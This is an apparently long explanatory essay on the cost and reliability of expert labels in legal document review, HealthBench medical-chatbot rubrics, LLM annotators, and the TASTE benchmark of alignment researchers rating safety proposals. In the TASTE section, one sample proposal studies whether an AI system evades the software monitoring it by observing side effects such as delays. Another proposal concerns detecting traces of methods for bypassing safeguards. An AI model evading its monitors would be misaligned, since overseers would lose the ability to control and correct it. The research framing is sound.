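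The students could have been careful with most documents and still had very low precision on the first request, because only about 1,500 of the 569,034 messages were relevant. A reviewer who wrongly marks 4% of the irrelevant messages as relevant would select about 22,000 of them, far more than there are relevant messages.

The reference standard is open to objection because the appeals came from the teams, so the corrections tended to move the labels toward the teams' answers. Nobody argued the first reviewer's side. Grossman and Cormack reply that the senior lawyers could reject any appeal, and that mistakes nobody appealed would usually make the human reviewers look better than they were. This answers most of the objection well, but it assumes that the senior lawyers would have ruled the same way without reading one-sided arguments.

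Grossman and Cormack also had a stake in the result. Cormack ran the Waterloo team, and Grossman was the senior lawyer whose rulings set the standard for the request about destroyed documents. Leaving out that request changes little. On the other four, the assisted reviews average 76.9% recall and 84.9% precision, and the manual reviews average 64.9% and 33.3%.

Grossman and Cormack studied two of the eleven teams, which they selected as the most likely to show an advantage. Only six of the 24 submissions reached an F1 of 0.7, and a submission on destroyed documents from a team they did not select had a recall of 20%. Their comparison therefore shows that technology-assisted review can match or beat reading everything, as the paper's title says, but not that it usually does. A law firm that buys a tool still has to check its own results.

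### Is relevance a matter of opinion?

If lawyers disagree about relevance because it is a matter of taste, a score based on one senior lawyer's answers mostly measures agreement with that lawyer. In the e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), Ralph Losey calls this the "fuzzy lens" problem and cites researchers who consider relevance inherently vague.

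Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that disagreement does not prove there is no right answer. They asked eleven lawyers, judges and academics to judge by eye which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than wide. The eleven gave nine different sets of answers, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled every case.

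Relevance can't be measured the way length can, so the analogy alone does not prove much. Grossman and Cormack also examined a random sample of the labels that the senior lawyers had reversed. They judged over 90% of those documents to be clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, so in those cases either the original reviewer or the senior lawyer had made a mistake.

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article examines 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two requests. It classes 65% as plain errors. For example, a reviewer marked an email irrelevant to the request about destroying documents, although its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another 31% depended on how the senior lawyer defined relevance. Automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full, for instance, counted as relevant because they told employees to delete messages. Only 4% seemed truly arguable.

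The two people who made these judgments were defending their own earlier study, but the shredding email is hard to explain as a difference of opinion. Another senior lawyer could reasonably have excluded the mailbox warnings, however, so about a third of the missed documents were errors only under one person's reading of the request. That is acceptable in a lawsuit, where a single lawyer is responsible for the response. If a project's labels need to be valid beyond one expert's judgment, a second expert would need to judge some of the same items.

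### When to stop, and how to check

In continuous learning, relevant documents become rarer as the lawyer works down the ranking, which helps show when to stop. At $3 a document, a batch of 1,000 costs $3,000 to read. That is $5 per relevant document if 600 are relevant, and $150 if only 20 are. Cormack and Grossman saw the rate of finding relevant documents fall noticeably at about 70% recall. They left the best stopping rule to later research, partly because the legal test is whether further searching would be worth the expense in the particular case.

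The signal cannot reveal a type of document that the model has never learned to recognize, so before finishing, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents they are about to discard. A labeling project needs the same kind of random audit after routing items by model disagreement.

Suppose a company searches a million documents and produces 50,000, of which 40,000 are relevant. It discards the other 950,000. Lawyers read a random 2,400 of the discarded documents and find 12 relevant ones, a rate of 0.5%. Then

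missed documents ≈ 950,000 × 12 / 2,400 = 4,750

recall ≈ 40,000 / (40,000 + 4,750) = 89%

The estimate is uncertain because the sample contains only 12 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.26% to 0.87%, which means 2,450 to 8,300 missed documents and a recall of 83% to 94%. The sample costs $7,200. If a sample twice as large contained 24 relevant documents, the recall range would narrow only to about 85% to 93%.

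The rate of relevant documents among the discards can be reassuringly low even when recall is poor. If the company had found only 4,000 relevant documents instead of 40,000, the same 0.5% would still mean 4,750 missed documents, but recall would be 46%. Recall is the more important number, and a lawyer who reports only the 0.5% omits it.

A few labeling errors in the sample also change the recall estimate. If half of the 12 documents marked relevant were actually irrelevant, the estimated number of missed documents would fall to 2,375 and recall would rise to 94%. If the reader had overlooked four other relevant documents, the estimate would be 6,333 missed documents and 86% recall. A senior lawyer can check the 12 in a few minutes and correct any wrongly marked relevant. Finding overlooked documents requires rereading at least some of the other 2,388.

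The senior lawyer should also look at what the 12 documents are, because recall gives a lunch invitation that mentions a relevant deal the same weight as an order to destroy evidence. If the 12 are minor or repeat the content of documents already produced, the company can reasonably stop. If several are of a type the review had not found before, the lawyers can label them, retrain the model and continue.

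### What courts required

At the end of 2011, Pace and Zakaras found no published case in which a named party had used this kind of software for review. Judge Andrew Peck gave the first court approval in February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit in New York involving about three million emails. He did not require the software's use in other cases.

Under the approved procedure, the defendant's lawyers would train the software over several rounds and show the other side all non-privileged training documents, including those labeled irrelevant. At the end they would check a random 2,399 of the discarded documents, the usual sample size for estimating a percentage to within 2 points. The actual margin is much smaller when relevant documents are rare, as in the worked example. A 2-point margin would be too wide here, since 2% of 950,000 documents is 19,000.

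The defendant had also wanted to limit the review in advance to the 40,000 highest-ranked documents. Peck refused because the right cutoff depended on what the review turned up. The decision required an open procedure and a check of the results, but no minimum recall.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), one of the opinions Grossman and Cormack have collected, Peck observed that the choice of the first training documents matters much less with continuous learning. This removes one of the main disputes between the two sides.

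In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff asked Judge Peck to make the city use technology-assisted review instead of keyword searches. Peck thought technology-assisted review was generally the better method but refused to order it, because the party that holds the documents can choose any reasonable method.

Courts allowed the technology without defining a good result. In January 2021, Grossman wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that lawyers still disagreed about what counts as a reasonable process or an acceptable outcome, and that no recognized body had set standards or certified tools.

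### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can label every document from the request and the senior lawyer's guidelines, without needing a first batch of labels. In the contract tests, GPT-4.1 seldom missed a relevant clause entirely, which is encouraging. But contracts tend to state their terms explicitly, while an email may make sense only alongside the messages before it, so a law firm cannot count on the same result.

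The savings also depend on the method the model replaces. The eight collections that Cormack and Grossman used averaged 640,000 documents. Having a language model label every document in a collection of that size would cost about $32,000 at $0.05 each, the price of a proxy label in earlier examples. Continuous learning needed about 9,400 readings per case to reach 75% recall, which cost $28,000. At half a cent per document, the language model would cost $3,200, but lawyers would usually still read the documents it selected to remove privileged ones. The language model's advantage is likely to be largest in cases with many relevant documents, if the lawyers are willing to hand over some of them unread.

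Tests of language models need a better reference standard than ordinary reviewers' labels. In the 2009 TREC samples, the senior lawyers reversed 1,552 of the 5,386 "relevant" labels and 1,100 of the 41,913 "not relevant" labels. A model that agreed with the final labels on every document would have 71% recall and 78% precision when scored against the first reviewers' labels. A weaker model that made the same mistakes as the first reviewers could score higher.

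A random test sample can also be too small to measure recall precisely. For the request about prepaid commodity deals, 2,400 random messages would contain about six relevant ones, so each one missed would lower measured recall by about 17 percentage points. The TREC organizers sampled more heavily from documents that at least one team had selected, then adjusted the estimates for the uneven sampling. A law firm could do the same, sampling more heavily from documents that either the language model or a continuous-learning model rates as relevant than from those that both reject.

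Who runs the test also matters, because a company that tests its own product can choose the requests, the guidelines and the lawyers who settle disputes. At TREC the organizers chose all three, although commercial teams took part and one organizer worked for H5. A firm comparing products could copy this by having its own senior lawyer write the guidelines and rule on disputed documents without knowing which product gave which label.

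A language model that misapplies the guideline on mailbox warnings could drop all of them from a production. The senior lawyer can correct the instructions and rerun the model, whereas with human reviewers the firm would have to retrain each person and pay for a second reading.

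## Medical chatbots: physicians write the rubric, a model applies it

In document review, a language model can label a whole collection using one set of guidelines from a senior lawyer. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in May 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which list what an answer should and should not contain. A language model then checks a chatbot's answer against the rubric, so physicians don't have to label the answers themselves.

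*ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations came partly from software and partly from people trying to expose chatbots' weaknesses.

### How one answer gets its score

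Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test that anyone can run, works through an illustrative case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The chatbot explains why doctors prescribe insulin and describes when to check blood sugar and which warning signs to watch for. It adds that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, and tells her to follow her doctor's dosing instructions. The grading model takes each criterion separately and decides whether the answer meets it:

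| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about dosing | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | No | 0 |
| Explains in overly technical terms | −2 | No | 0 |

The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points, here 22/22, or 100%. An answer that ignored the needles and invented a clinical fact would earn 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, or 36%. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all conversations.

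If the model wrongly decided that the answer had not addressed the needles, this conversation's score would drop from 100% to 73%. Scattered mistakes like this mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but a grader that is consistently too lenient or too strict shifts the average.

Real criteria can be much more specific. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that takes away 8 points for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Checking whether an answer contains such a statement takes much less medical knowledge than knowing that the statement matters.

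### What the physicians' time bought

Each physician wrote about 185 criteria on average (48,562 / 262), for about 19 conversations. The hours are my estimate. If a criterion takes 3 to 10 minutes, including a share of the time needed to read the conversation and set the points, then

- at 3 minutes: 2,430 hours, or 9 per physician, worth $437,000 at $180 an hour
- at 10 minutes: 8,090 hours, or 31 per physician, worth $1.46 million

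Testing another chatbot adds no physician time. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 57,237 criteria across the 5,000 rubrics, more than the 48,562 distinct criteria because some appear in many rubrics. At half a cent per check, the lower price in the document review example, grading a chatbot on all of them costs about $290. At one minute per check, physicians would need 954 hours per chatbot, which would cost $172,000. On these estimates, the savings on grading would cover the cost of writing the rubrics after three to nine tests.

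Other researchers can use the rubrics too. Agnoli and colleagues, a Northwestern University team whose coders had no clinical expertise, sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. GPT-4.1 checked 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, which would have taken physicians about 690 hours at one minute per criterion. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. The total is low partly because some criteria reward asking the user for missing information, which a search summary can hardly do.

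Some of the physician cost of evaluating chatbots is recurring, however. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes new rubrics. Even at one minute each, those reviews would take 11,700 hours and cost $2.1 million, more than the highest estimate for writing HealthBench. Benchmarks on new subjects also require new experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a later benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop.

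### Checking the grader against physicians

The savings are worthwhile only if the model applies the criteria about as well as a physician would. OpenAI tested this with 34 shared criteria, which physicians had written for use in many conversations. A shared criterion went into a conversation's rubric only if at least two thirds of the physicians consulted agreed it was relevant.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians independently decided whether the answer met the criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

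The measure of agreement was *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which keeps the more common label from dominating. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that labeled everything "met" would have 77% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

GPT-4.1, the grading model, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen answers and got 0.707 for the model and 0.681 when they scored physicians against one another. The model therefore agreed with a physician about as well as a second physician would.

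That standard is fairly low. With 77% of grades "met" and 22.5% disagreement, kappa between two physicians is about 0.36. When one physician said an answer failed a criterion, the other agreed only about half the time. The model could also grade more accurately than a single physician. If every case had a right answer, and physicians made independent mistakes at the same rate whether or not the answer met the criterion, a grader that was always right would have a macro F1 of about 0.78 against a physician's grades.

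Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so there is little to gain from modeling each doctor separately, as Guan and colleagues did with retinal photographs. The physicians did not disagree less on cases that seemed to fall within their own specialty, but this result is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

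Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out details that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.2% of cases where physicians had found no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where medicine has no settled answer. Rewriting vague conversations is probably a better use of a physician's time than adding another grader, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

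Routing would be hard to set up for this kind of task. The best model for predicting which cases physicians would disagree on had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing, compared with about 0.78 for retinal photographs.

### Criteria that only one physician wrote

The 34 shared criteria make up only 14% of HealthBench's rubric entries. A physician wrote each of the other 86% for a particular conversation, and the check against physicians did not cover those criteria.

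The model may well apply these criteria more accurately than the shared ones, since "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" leaves less to interpretation than a general rule about when to refer a patient. But a physician may ask for something colleagues would consider unnecessary, or give a minor point too much weight. The rubric may also lack a criterion for the mistake a chatbot actually makes. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that HealthBench was less able to distinguish some types of error, and examined its rubrics to find out why.

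*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan, describes flaws that clinicians found when they reviewed the criteria. In one conversation, a user asks which screenings a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer should have. Two criteria each gave 7 points for material such as blood pressure checks and general lifestyle advice, while others in the same rubric deducted points for straying from the question. Of the 67 items flagged in the review, about a third had problems already present in the original criteria, including contradictions, duplicates and unfinished text. That share covers only flagged items, so it is not the error rate for HealthBench as a whole.

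A random audit could estimate that rate. Suppose two other physicians each examine the same 500 randomly chosen single-author criteria and decide whether each one is sound and whether the model applied it correctly to a sample answer. At two minutes per criterion, this takes 33 physician-hours and costs $6,000. If 50 criteria are wrong, the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 13%. The physicians' labels could also correct the model's average score, as in prediction-powered inference.

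*NPCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about a cancer of the upper throat, includes an audit of this kind for its grading model. Physicians labeled 1,017 criteria on 54 answers from nine chatbots, 859 of them without knowing which chatbot had written the answer. At one minute per label, that would take about 17 hours.

### HealthBench Professional: at least three physicians per task

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on clinicians' own work, in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes three phases:

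1. A physician holds a conversation with a chatbot, writes the rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 7.
2. Physicians independently review the conversation for realism and difficulty, and check the quality of the rubric.
3. A final adjudication resolves ambiguities and confirms that the task is clinically accurate and relevant.

A total of 190 physicians took part, and at least three adjudicated each task. Only 525 of 15,079 candidate conversations made it into the benchmark. If each candidate took just 15 minutes of one physician's time, the total would be about 3,770 hours and $679,000, or $1,300 per finished task. By the estimates above, the first version cost $90 to $290 per conversation. Much of the difference comes from discarding candidates, since OpenAI deliberately favored hard ones.

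OpenAI also had physicians answer the tasks themselves. Each task went to someone in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product OpenAI launched at the same time, scored 59.0. The largest gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians was in writing and documentation, where they scored 64.1 and 32.1 respectively.

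Specialists with unlimited time earned fewer than half of the points in rubrics written by other physicians, partly because the tasks are hard by design. But a rubric also reflects what its author wanted to read, so a good doctor who writes a short, correct reply can miss many of the points. On the first HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 13. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* notes that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers to medical questions.

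A score built mostly from positive points also favors long answers, because each extra statement may meet another criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points.

The heavier review suggests that OpenAI did not consider one physician's rubric reliable enough for difficult clinical work, but it does not show how often the first version's rubrics are wrong. Counting the criteria that changed between the first phase and the last would measure errors more directly, at least for tasks of this kind.

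Even with several reviewers, some criteria are still questionable. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects patients' real outcomes, compared 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about medical content, the guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28 (3%). The rest either had no match in the cited guideline or addressed questions the guideline left open. A language model did most of the matching, and people checked it. A criterion that departs from a guideline may still be right, because an experienced specialist may have good reason to disagree.

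The two designs suit different purposes. Dorner and Hardt's result implies that a team that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better is better served by many tasks with one author each than by a few tasks with several reviewers. A test with 5,000 tasks has about a third of the random error of one with 525. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, estimate that error at about 2.3 points for their own system on HealthBench Professional, which makes small leads unreliable. But Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that labeling mistakes do not favor the worse system, and rubrics that reward length could favor it. Rubrics checked by several reviewers are worth the expense when the claim is one such as "better than a specialist".

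Scores from the more careful rubrics still depend on which model applies them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's medical system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference is almost as large as the system's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians. They also found that the standard testing code used only the last message of a conversation, although 115 of the 525 tasks had earlier messages that mattered. Using the full conversation raised the score by 5 points.

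Similar changes appear on the first HealthBench. Inspect Evals reran OpenAI's o3 on 250 conversations with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini, and got a score of 50.5 instead of the published 60. The smaller sample may explain part of the drop. A team comparing chatbots should therefore grade all of them itself, with the same grading model and settings, rather than rely on published scores.

### Cheaper ways to share out the reviewing

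A project can involve more than one physician without three full reviews per task. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among 14 clinicians. Two defined the tasks, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence and two ruled only on disputed criteria. Each criterion had to describe a single behavior, and each medical claim needed a traceable source.

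If each criterion must cite a source, people who aren't specialists in the disease can do some of the checking by comparing the criterion with the cited passage. This works less well for criteria about judgment or tone, which no guideline covers. The plan also relies on someone raising a dispute, so the undisputed criteria need a random audit.

### Giving models the experts' own guidelines

HealthBench's rubrics break a judgment into small questions. Many labeling projects instead give annotators one set of guidelines and ask them to choose a category for each item. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They gave six models the original guidelines for five expert-labeled datasets and compared the models' labels with the experts' on 200 items from each dataset.

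| Task | Choices | Best ordinary model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of contract clause (CUAD) | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Part of a COVID-19 research abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Central bank's stance on interest rates | 3 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 67.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Function of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

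The last two columns show *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did slightly better than the ordinary models on most tasks, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Tseng and colleagues also had three models discuss the items they had labeled differently. The discussions raised accuracy and brought the models to near-perfect agreement, with fewer than 10 items unresolved after two rounds. But the models sometimes agreed on a wrong label, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer even when another model had the right one. The retina specialists could point out lesions that their colleagues had missed, but the models had all read the same text and guidelines, so they had little new information to share.

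Tseng and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet directly replace expert annotators, but the models they tested are now old and their instructions included no worked examples. They also did not measure how often a single expert matches the consensus labels, so the gap between model and expert is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) has a better design for this comparison, because physicians and nine language models rate the same answers with one rubric and the study measures the reliability of both.

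### When written rules are enough

The models did best with 32 clause types and worst with seven functions of a passage in a court decision, so the number of choices does not explain which tasks went well. A liability cap can usually be recognized from the wording of the contract, but whether a paragraph of a judgment states a rule or applies it can depend on the rest of the decision, which the annotator does not see.

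A model can thus apply written rules well when the text settles the question and the rules define where each category ends. It does badly when the answer depends on information outside the text, or when the experts who wrote the rules relied on unwritten distinctions. Researchers can sometimes fix the second problem by asking experts to explain their labels on disputed items, as He and colleagues did with tutors' remarks.

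Labeling evaluative language, meaning words that express praise, blame or emotion, remains difficult for both people and models. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), agreement was too low for either the human or the machine labels to be reliable training data. The guidelines did not say whether to label only explicit evaluations or implied ones as well. The annotators labeled whole sentences without marking the words they were responding to, so the researchers could not tell what had led to a label. Rating a safety proposal may have more in common with this task than with finding a liability cap.

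*Thomson* (2026), which describes how to train specialized language models, points out that if experts apply the rules inconsistently, nobody can tell whether a model applies them correctly. It recommends looking for gaps in the guidelines before paying experts to label anything. A pilot round like those of the imaging teams would then show whether specialists apply the rules consistently enough for a model's score to be meaningful.

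## Alignment researchers as raters: two datasets from 2026

In the summer of 2026 two groups published sets of ratings by alignment researchers. One group scored short proposals for safety experiments, and the other scored critiques of written positions on subjects such as AI risk and ethics. Both groups described the rating work in enough detail to estimate how many hours it took and how much the raters' disagreements shrank.

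### Ratings that no later fact settles

In the Swedish screening trial, biopsies and a cancer registry eventually showed which women had cancer. A lawsuit has no such check, but a senior lawyer has the authority to decide which documents are relevant. Research proposals have neither a later check nor a person with that authority. If a program funds a project on deceptive models instead of one on testing safeguards, nobody finds out what the safeguards project would have achieved. Even if both go ahead, their value may depend on how future AI systems behave. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the judgment of experienced researchers in place of a known answer and looks for the cases on which they agree.

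Philosophical arguments pose a similar problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating it. They rate the arguments, not the conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is right may still agree that a particular objection to it is relevant and well made. As evidence, they note that few philosophical debates have ever been settled, while both sides often accept the same arguments as important.

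Both datasets use some researchers' conclusions as the reference standard. High agreement among the researchers is a good sign, but it could also come from shared training or taste.

### Ninety hours of proposal ratings

To build TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each proposal, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then drafted 80 new proposals for each of these *prompts*. Automated filters, and an AI agent that received human feedback, cut the 80 to three. The final dataset has 45 prompts and 135 proposals.

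A finished proposal is about 250 words long and describes a problem, some research questions, a deliverable and an approach. One proposal is to study whether an AI system gets better at evading the software that monitors it if it can observe that software's side effects, such as delays.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, four to each prompt:

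1. Each of the four read the three proposals alone, scored them from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They had 90 minutes for every five prompts.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for 60 minutes per five prompts.
3. Each researcher submitted revised scores and a revised confidence level, and was free to keep the old ones.

A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, 3 meant something a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The total time follows from the schedule:

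45 prompts / 5 = 9 groups of prompts

9 groups × 4 researchers × (1.5 + 1) hours = 90 researcher-hours

The researchers spent 54 of the 90 hours reading and scoring proposals and 36 discussing them. For each proposal, a researcher spent about six minutes on reading and scoring and four on discussion. That is little time to judge whether a research plan is new, feasible and important, especially since some proposals fell outside the rater's specialty. The 90 hours also exclude the time the team spent writing instructions, checking prompts and recruiting raters.

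### What discussion changed and what filtering changed

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Those two had rated the same prompt but had never discussed it with the first researcher. Comparing partners would have been less informative, because people who have just discussed something tend to agree whether or not they are right.

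| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers' first impressions were almost useless for predicting one another's.

Baig and colleagues credit discussion and confidence filtering together with raising agreement by 15 points, from 53% to 68%. Their table roughly separates the two effects. Keeping only the strong labels from the first round, without discussion, raised agreement by 6 points, while discussion without filtering lowered it by 4. Discussion seems to have helped only on the labels that researchers felt sure of afterward, where agreement was 9 points higher than on the strong labels from before discussion.

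Even that 9-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons and the 59% from 70, so each has a margin of error of about 12 points. The two figures also describe different sets of labels, because researchers could change their confidence as well as their scores. A researcher who learned of a misreading might have corrected the ranking, which improves the label, or lowered their confidence from "strong" to "medium", which removes the label from the group. Following the original strong labels through the discussion would show how much each kind of change contributed.

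Baig and colleagues tested one simpler explanation, that combining two opinions cancels random errors. They averaged each researcher's scores with the partner's, using the strong labels from before the discussion. Agreement was 57%, no better than before. This suggests that the conversation added something, although the figure comes from only 44 comparisons. The study had no group that spent the discussion time rereading the proposals alone, so the benefit of talking cannot be separated from the benefit of a second look.

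### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions, and Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, summarized 129 disagreements and sorted them by main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
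| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Doubt about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A language model did the sorting, so the shares are approximate. Misreadings, confusing text, unknown earlier work and doubts about the prompt account for 37%. A short conversation, or better writing and instructions, could settle many of these. The first two rows account for 44%, and a conversation is less likely to settle those.

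In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether methods for bypassing a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, because it was a simple and necessary first step. The partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. The first researcher then scored the two proposals equally, but both researchers kept their original rankings. Neither could point to a mistake the other had made, whereas a retina specialist on an adjudication panel could show a colleague an overlooked lesion.

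Baig and colleagues recommend giving future raters proposals from their own narrower specialties. That should help with raters not knowing earlier work, and perhaps with their expectations about techniques. It would do less about differences in how raters weigh criteria, since two specialists in the same field can still value novelty differently.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The finished benchmark consists of pairs of proposals, each with a label for the better one. A pair qualified if the same researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and, after discussion, had strong confidence in both ratings. Among strong-confidence, post-discussion labels on proposals for the same prompt, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of comparisons from 58 to 18. Researchers gave 72% of proposals a 2 or a 3, so a pair with a two-point gap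 must include at least one less common score.

To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different prompts, which they could do because all the scores are on one scale. A researcher who gives one proposal a 1 and ten others a 3 produces ten pairs from 11 scores. The result was 166 pairs, 147 of them across prompts, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them and one researcher's scores decided 110. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

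The rating took 90 hours for 92 pairs, or about 59 minutes per pair. Some pairs share proposals, so together they provide less information than 92 separate comparisons would. The pairs also leave out 85 of the 135 proposals, so the rating took 1.8 hours for each of the 50 included.

One researcher, R1, supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Three researchers supplied 79, and four of the ten supplied none. Filtering on self-reported confidence gives most of the influence to whoever most often feels sure, and R1 did not predict the others' views especially well. R1 agreed with held-out researchers on 59% of all first-round labels and only 62% of strong labels after discussion. The six other researchers who gave strong labels after discussion reached 75% on theirs, though from only 28 comparisons.

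For pairs from different prompts, often no other researcher had scored both proposals. In those cases, Baig and colleagues drew one held-out researcher's score for each proposal and checked whether the two scores favored the same proposal as the label. Agreement over the whole benchmark was 77%, measured on the 85 pairs where the drawn scores were not tied. This method probably understates agreement somewhat, because a strict scorer may have rated one proposal and a lenient scorer the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

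Other choices also push the estimate upward. The team chose its filters after seeing which ones raised agreement in the same set of ratings, so some of the 77% may be luck. The figure also depends on which pairs were removed by the limit of ten. When the researchers removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. They also left out ratings on 24 more prompts, which started from published papers and used only four of the ten raters. Agreement on those prompts was much lower.

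The 77% measures how often one researcher's label matches other researchers' scores, though Baig and colleagues describe it as expert human performance. Suppose every pair had a right answer, and the label and the held-out scores were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. Agreement of 77% would then mean each was right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would score about 87% on the benchmark. But disagreements like the one over novelty make it doubtful that every pair has a right answer.

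### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 language models pairs of proposals and the instructions the researchers had received, and asked for the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the prompt.

Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 58%. Most of the others were near 50%, including two of the strongest general models of the time, Claude Opus 5 (51%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5, which came out nine months later.

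With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. Fable 5's lead alone is therefore weak evidence that it can judge proposals. Its improvement with longer reasoning is somewhat better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both setups.

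The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four heavily used proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52, agreement among researchers was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Baig and colleagues did not measure how well a researcher working alone would do on these pairs.

The results were sensitive to small changes in the test. Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting a particular researcher's choice and 62% when giving its own opinion. Reversing the order of two proposals changed one model's stated probability by 25 points on average, so the team averaged both orders.

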